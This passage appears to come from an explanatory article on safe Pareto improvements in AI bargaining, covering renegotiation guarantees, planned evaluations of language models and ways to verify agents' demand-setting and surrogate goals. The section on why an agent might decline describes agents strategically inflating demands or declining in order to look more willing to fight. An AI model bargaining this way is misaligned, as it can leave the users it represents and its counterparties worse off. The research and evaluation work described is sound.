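The theorem assumes that everyone knows all the payoffs and that the parties choose their programs independently. They don't have to be in equilibrium, or even have accurate beliefs about each other. Each party chooses the program that looks best given its own beliefs and, when two look equally good, prefers the one more willing to renegotiate. Each party must also be certain that nobody will punish this willingness, for example by rejecting a result they would otherwise have accepted. If the overlap grows to include results at least as good for everyone as the one already chosen, the rule for picking a result must not leave anyone worse off.

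Even many rounds of renegotiation can't guarantee more than this minimum, because two parties that each expect the other to offer almost everything in the last round will make only tiny concessions until then. The 2026 agenda also acknowledges that the published algorithm is flawed because it offers the guaranteed minimum even to a counterpart that renegotiates more aggressively. Making the offer depend on the counterpart's behaviour seems to fix this, but the agenda says the fix still needs formal confirmation.

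The guarantee does not help in an ordinary purchase, because a firm that concedes the entire surplus on a forklift gains zero, the same as with no deal. It helps when having no deal is worse than conceding everything. In the earlier game of Chicken, renegotiation would limit each driver's loss to 1, the loss from swerving when the other driver does not, instead of the 100 lost in a crash.

### Why an agent might decline

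A milder failure can encourage both sides to demand more. In the meeting game, suppose slot 3 is the fallback and the other assistant gives way with probability q. Insisting then earns 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q on average, while giving way always earns 1, so insisting is now better whenever q is above zero.

Suppose that without the fallback, each assistant gives way a quarter of the time.

| | Average for each user |
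|---|---|
| No fallback | 0.75 |
| Fallback, with demands unchanged | 1.38 |
| Fallback, with both always insisting | 1.00 |

Higher demands therefore cancel more than half of the gain from the fallback. If only one assistant starts to insist more often, the other assistant's user may get less than if that assistant had refused to take part.

The agenda lists this as one of three reasons to decline a safe Pareto improvement. Another is that a counterparty who refuses to take part may bargain harder against agents who do. The theorem assumes this doesn't happen, but DiGiovanni takes seriously the objection that counterparties might set their demands using crude information, such as whether an agent uses safe Pareto improvements at all. An agent could also decline because the parties insist on different improvements, and the guaranteed minimum solves only part of that problem. The Center on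 Long-Term Risk's *Research* page summarises a later post that adds another obstacle, which is that a party might decline in order to look more willing to fight.

A counterparty therefore needs assurance that taking part won't make the agent demand more. DiGiovanni describes two possible conditions. Under *participation independence*, the agent demands what it would have demanded if the counterparty had stayed out. Under *foreknowledge independence*, it demands what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that the counterparty would stay out. An agent that always demands 60%, because it expects most counterparties to take part, meets the first condition. It breaks the second if it would have demanded only 50% from a counterparty it knew would stay out. Researchers haven't settled whether the second, stricter condition is necessary.

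Neither condition clearly covers adjusting the odds of refusal. The agent refuses an offer of 4 dollars more often when the forklift owner accepts the rental as a fallback, but the owner still gets the same amount on average, so the owner has no reason to reject the arrangement. The owner would have a reason if the agent raised its fair share from 5 dollars to 6 or refused more often than the formula requires.

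### Testing current models

AI agents could also lose the option of a safe Pareto improvement by committing too early. For instance, a shopping agent whose rules forbid any agreement after a refusal can't use the rental. In DiGiovanni's own example, a developer forbids its AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI couldn't adopt a surrogate goal.

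The agenda includes planned tests of whether language models make such mistakes. Researchers would check whether a model endorses a rash commitment, including when a user asks for one, and whether it suggests a safe Pareto improvement where one would clearly help. They would also test whether models understand the definition, reason correctly about the other side's incentives, and look for relevant information before making a high-stakes commitment. The tests would start with chat conversations and move on to negotiations between agents that delegate to other agents.

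Results so far are limited. DiGiovanni reports that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), even with a lot of background material, but calls this anecdotal. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026*, its researchers have posted a brief report on their first tests and are building a benchmark of how well models understand SPIs. The update gives no failure rates, and the center says very limited staff capacity is holding the work back. A guide to the tests, *Evals for SPI-incompatible behavior and reasoning*, covers the workflow, the next steps and what should count as a clear failure.

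DiGiovanni expects that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and that evidence from current models may not carry over to later ones. Designers of shopping agents can run a more direct test by comparing the demands an agent makes when it has a milder fallback with those it makes when it has none.

### What agents would have to verify

Two agents that agree on a milder fallback have to trust each other to honour it. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study promises that the parties can check afterwards from what happened. One kind is disarmament, a promise not to take certain actions. If a buyer and seller promise not to file bogus complaints, each can see whether the other has broken the promise.

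Removing an action can also change how the parties play the rest of the game, so proofs that a promise is safe need assumptions about behaviour. A typical assumption is that agents play games with the same structure in the same way. Under that assumption, both sides benefit if the game without complaints has the same structure as the original but milder results. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also consider "token games", in which the parties play a separate game and then carry out the real actions they had agreed to attach to its result. A simulated trial could serve as the separate game.

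To confirm that an agent would have made the same demand if the counterparty had stayed out, the counterparty would have to inspect how the agent sets its demands, because observed behavior can't show this. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) mentions software that keeps an agent's basic demands separate from its renegotiation program. If the component that sets the demand never receives information about whether the counterparty is taking part, the demand can't depend on it. The counterparty could then check what information passes between the two components, which should be easier than checking a language model's reasoning.

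This would establish participation independence, but the designer might still have set higher demands because it expected most counterparties to take part. A bargaining rule published before the fallback existed would be some evidence against that.

With a surrogate goal, the counterparty has to believe that the agent will respond to a harmless threat as it would to a real one. DiGiovanni lists fine-tuning and tools for interpreting a model's internal workings as possible ways to implement such a goal and make it verifiable. One question in the agenda is whether an owner could avoid proving what its agent would have demanded by giving the agent a surrogate goal and then letting it make all bargaining decisions. The counterparty would then need to verify only the change of goal. DiGiovanni notes that surrogate goals may work only if the owner adopts them before making other bargaining commitments.

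### Why the agent still needs a punishment rule

These methods reduce what the parties lose when they fail to agree, but they don't deter unfair offers. To deter a proposer from offering 4 dollars out of 10, the agent's rule must still leave the proposer at least a dollar worse off on average than if the offer were accepted. A milder fallback can reduce the agent's loss to zero, but if it also reduces the proposer's loss from each refusal, the agent must refuse more often to deter the offer.

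The exception is a fallback that divides the surplus fairly. If an arbitrator would award each side 5 dollars at no cost, the agent could refuse every unfair offer and neither side would lose anything. But the parties would have to accept the arbitrator's standard of fairness beforehand, and safe Pareto improvements are meant for parties that can't agree on a standard.

A firm can protect itself without an agreement by arranging a backup, such as a rental from another company. The forklift's owner still gets nothing when the agent refuses, so the agent can keep its original odds of refusing, provided the backup doesn't change what the agent treats as a fair price. For most purchases, a backup is probably more useful than renegotiation because the owner doesn't have to verify anything.
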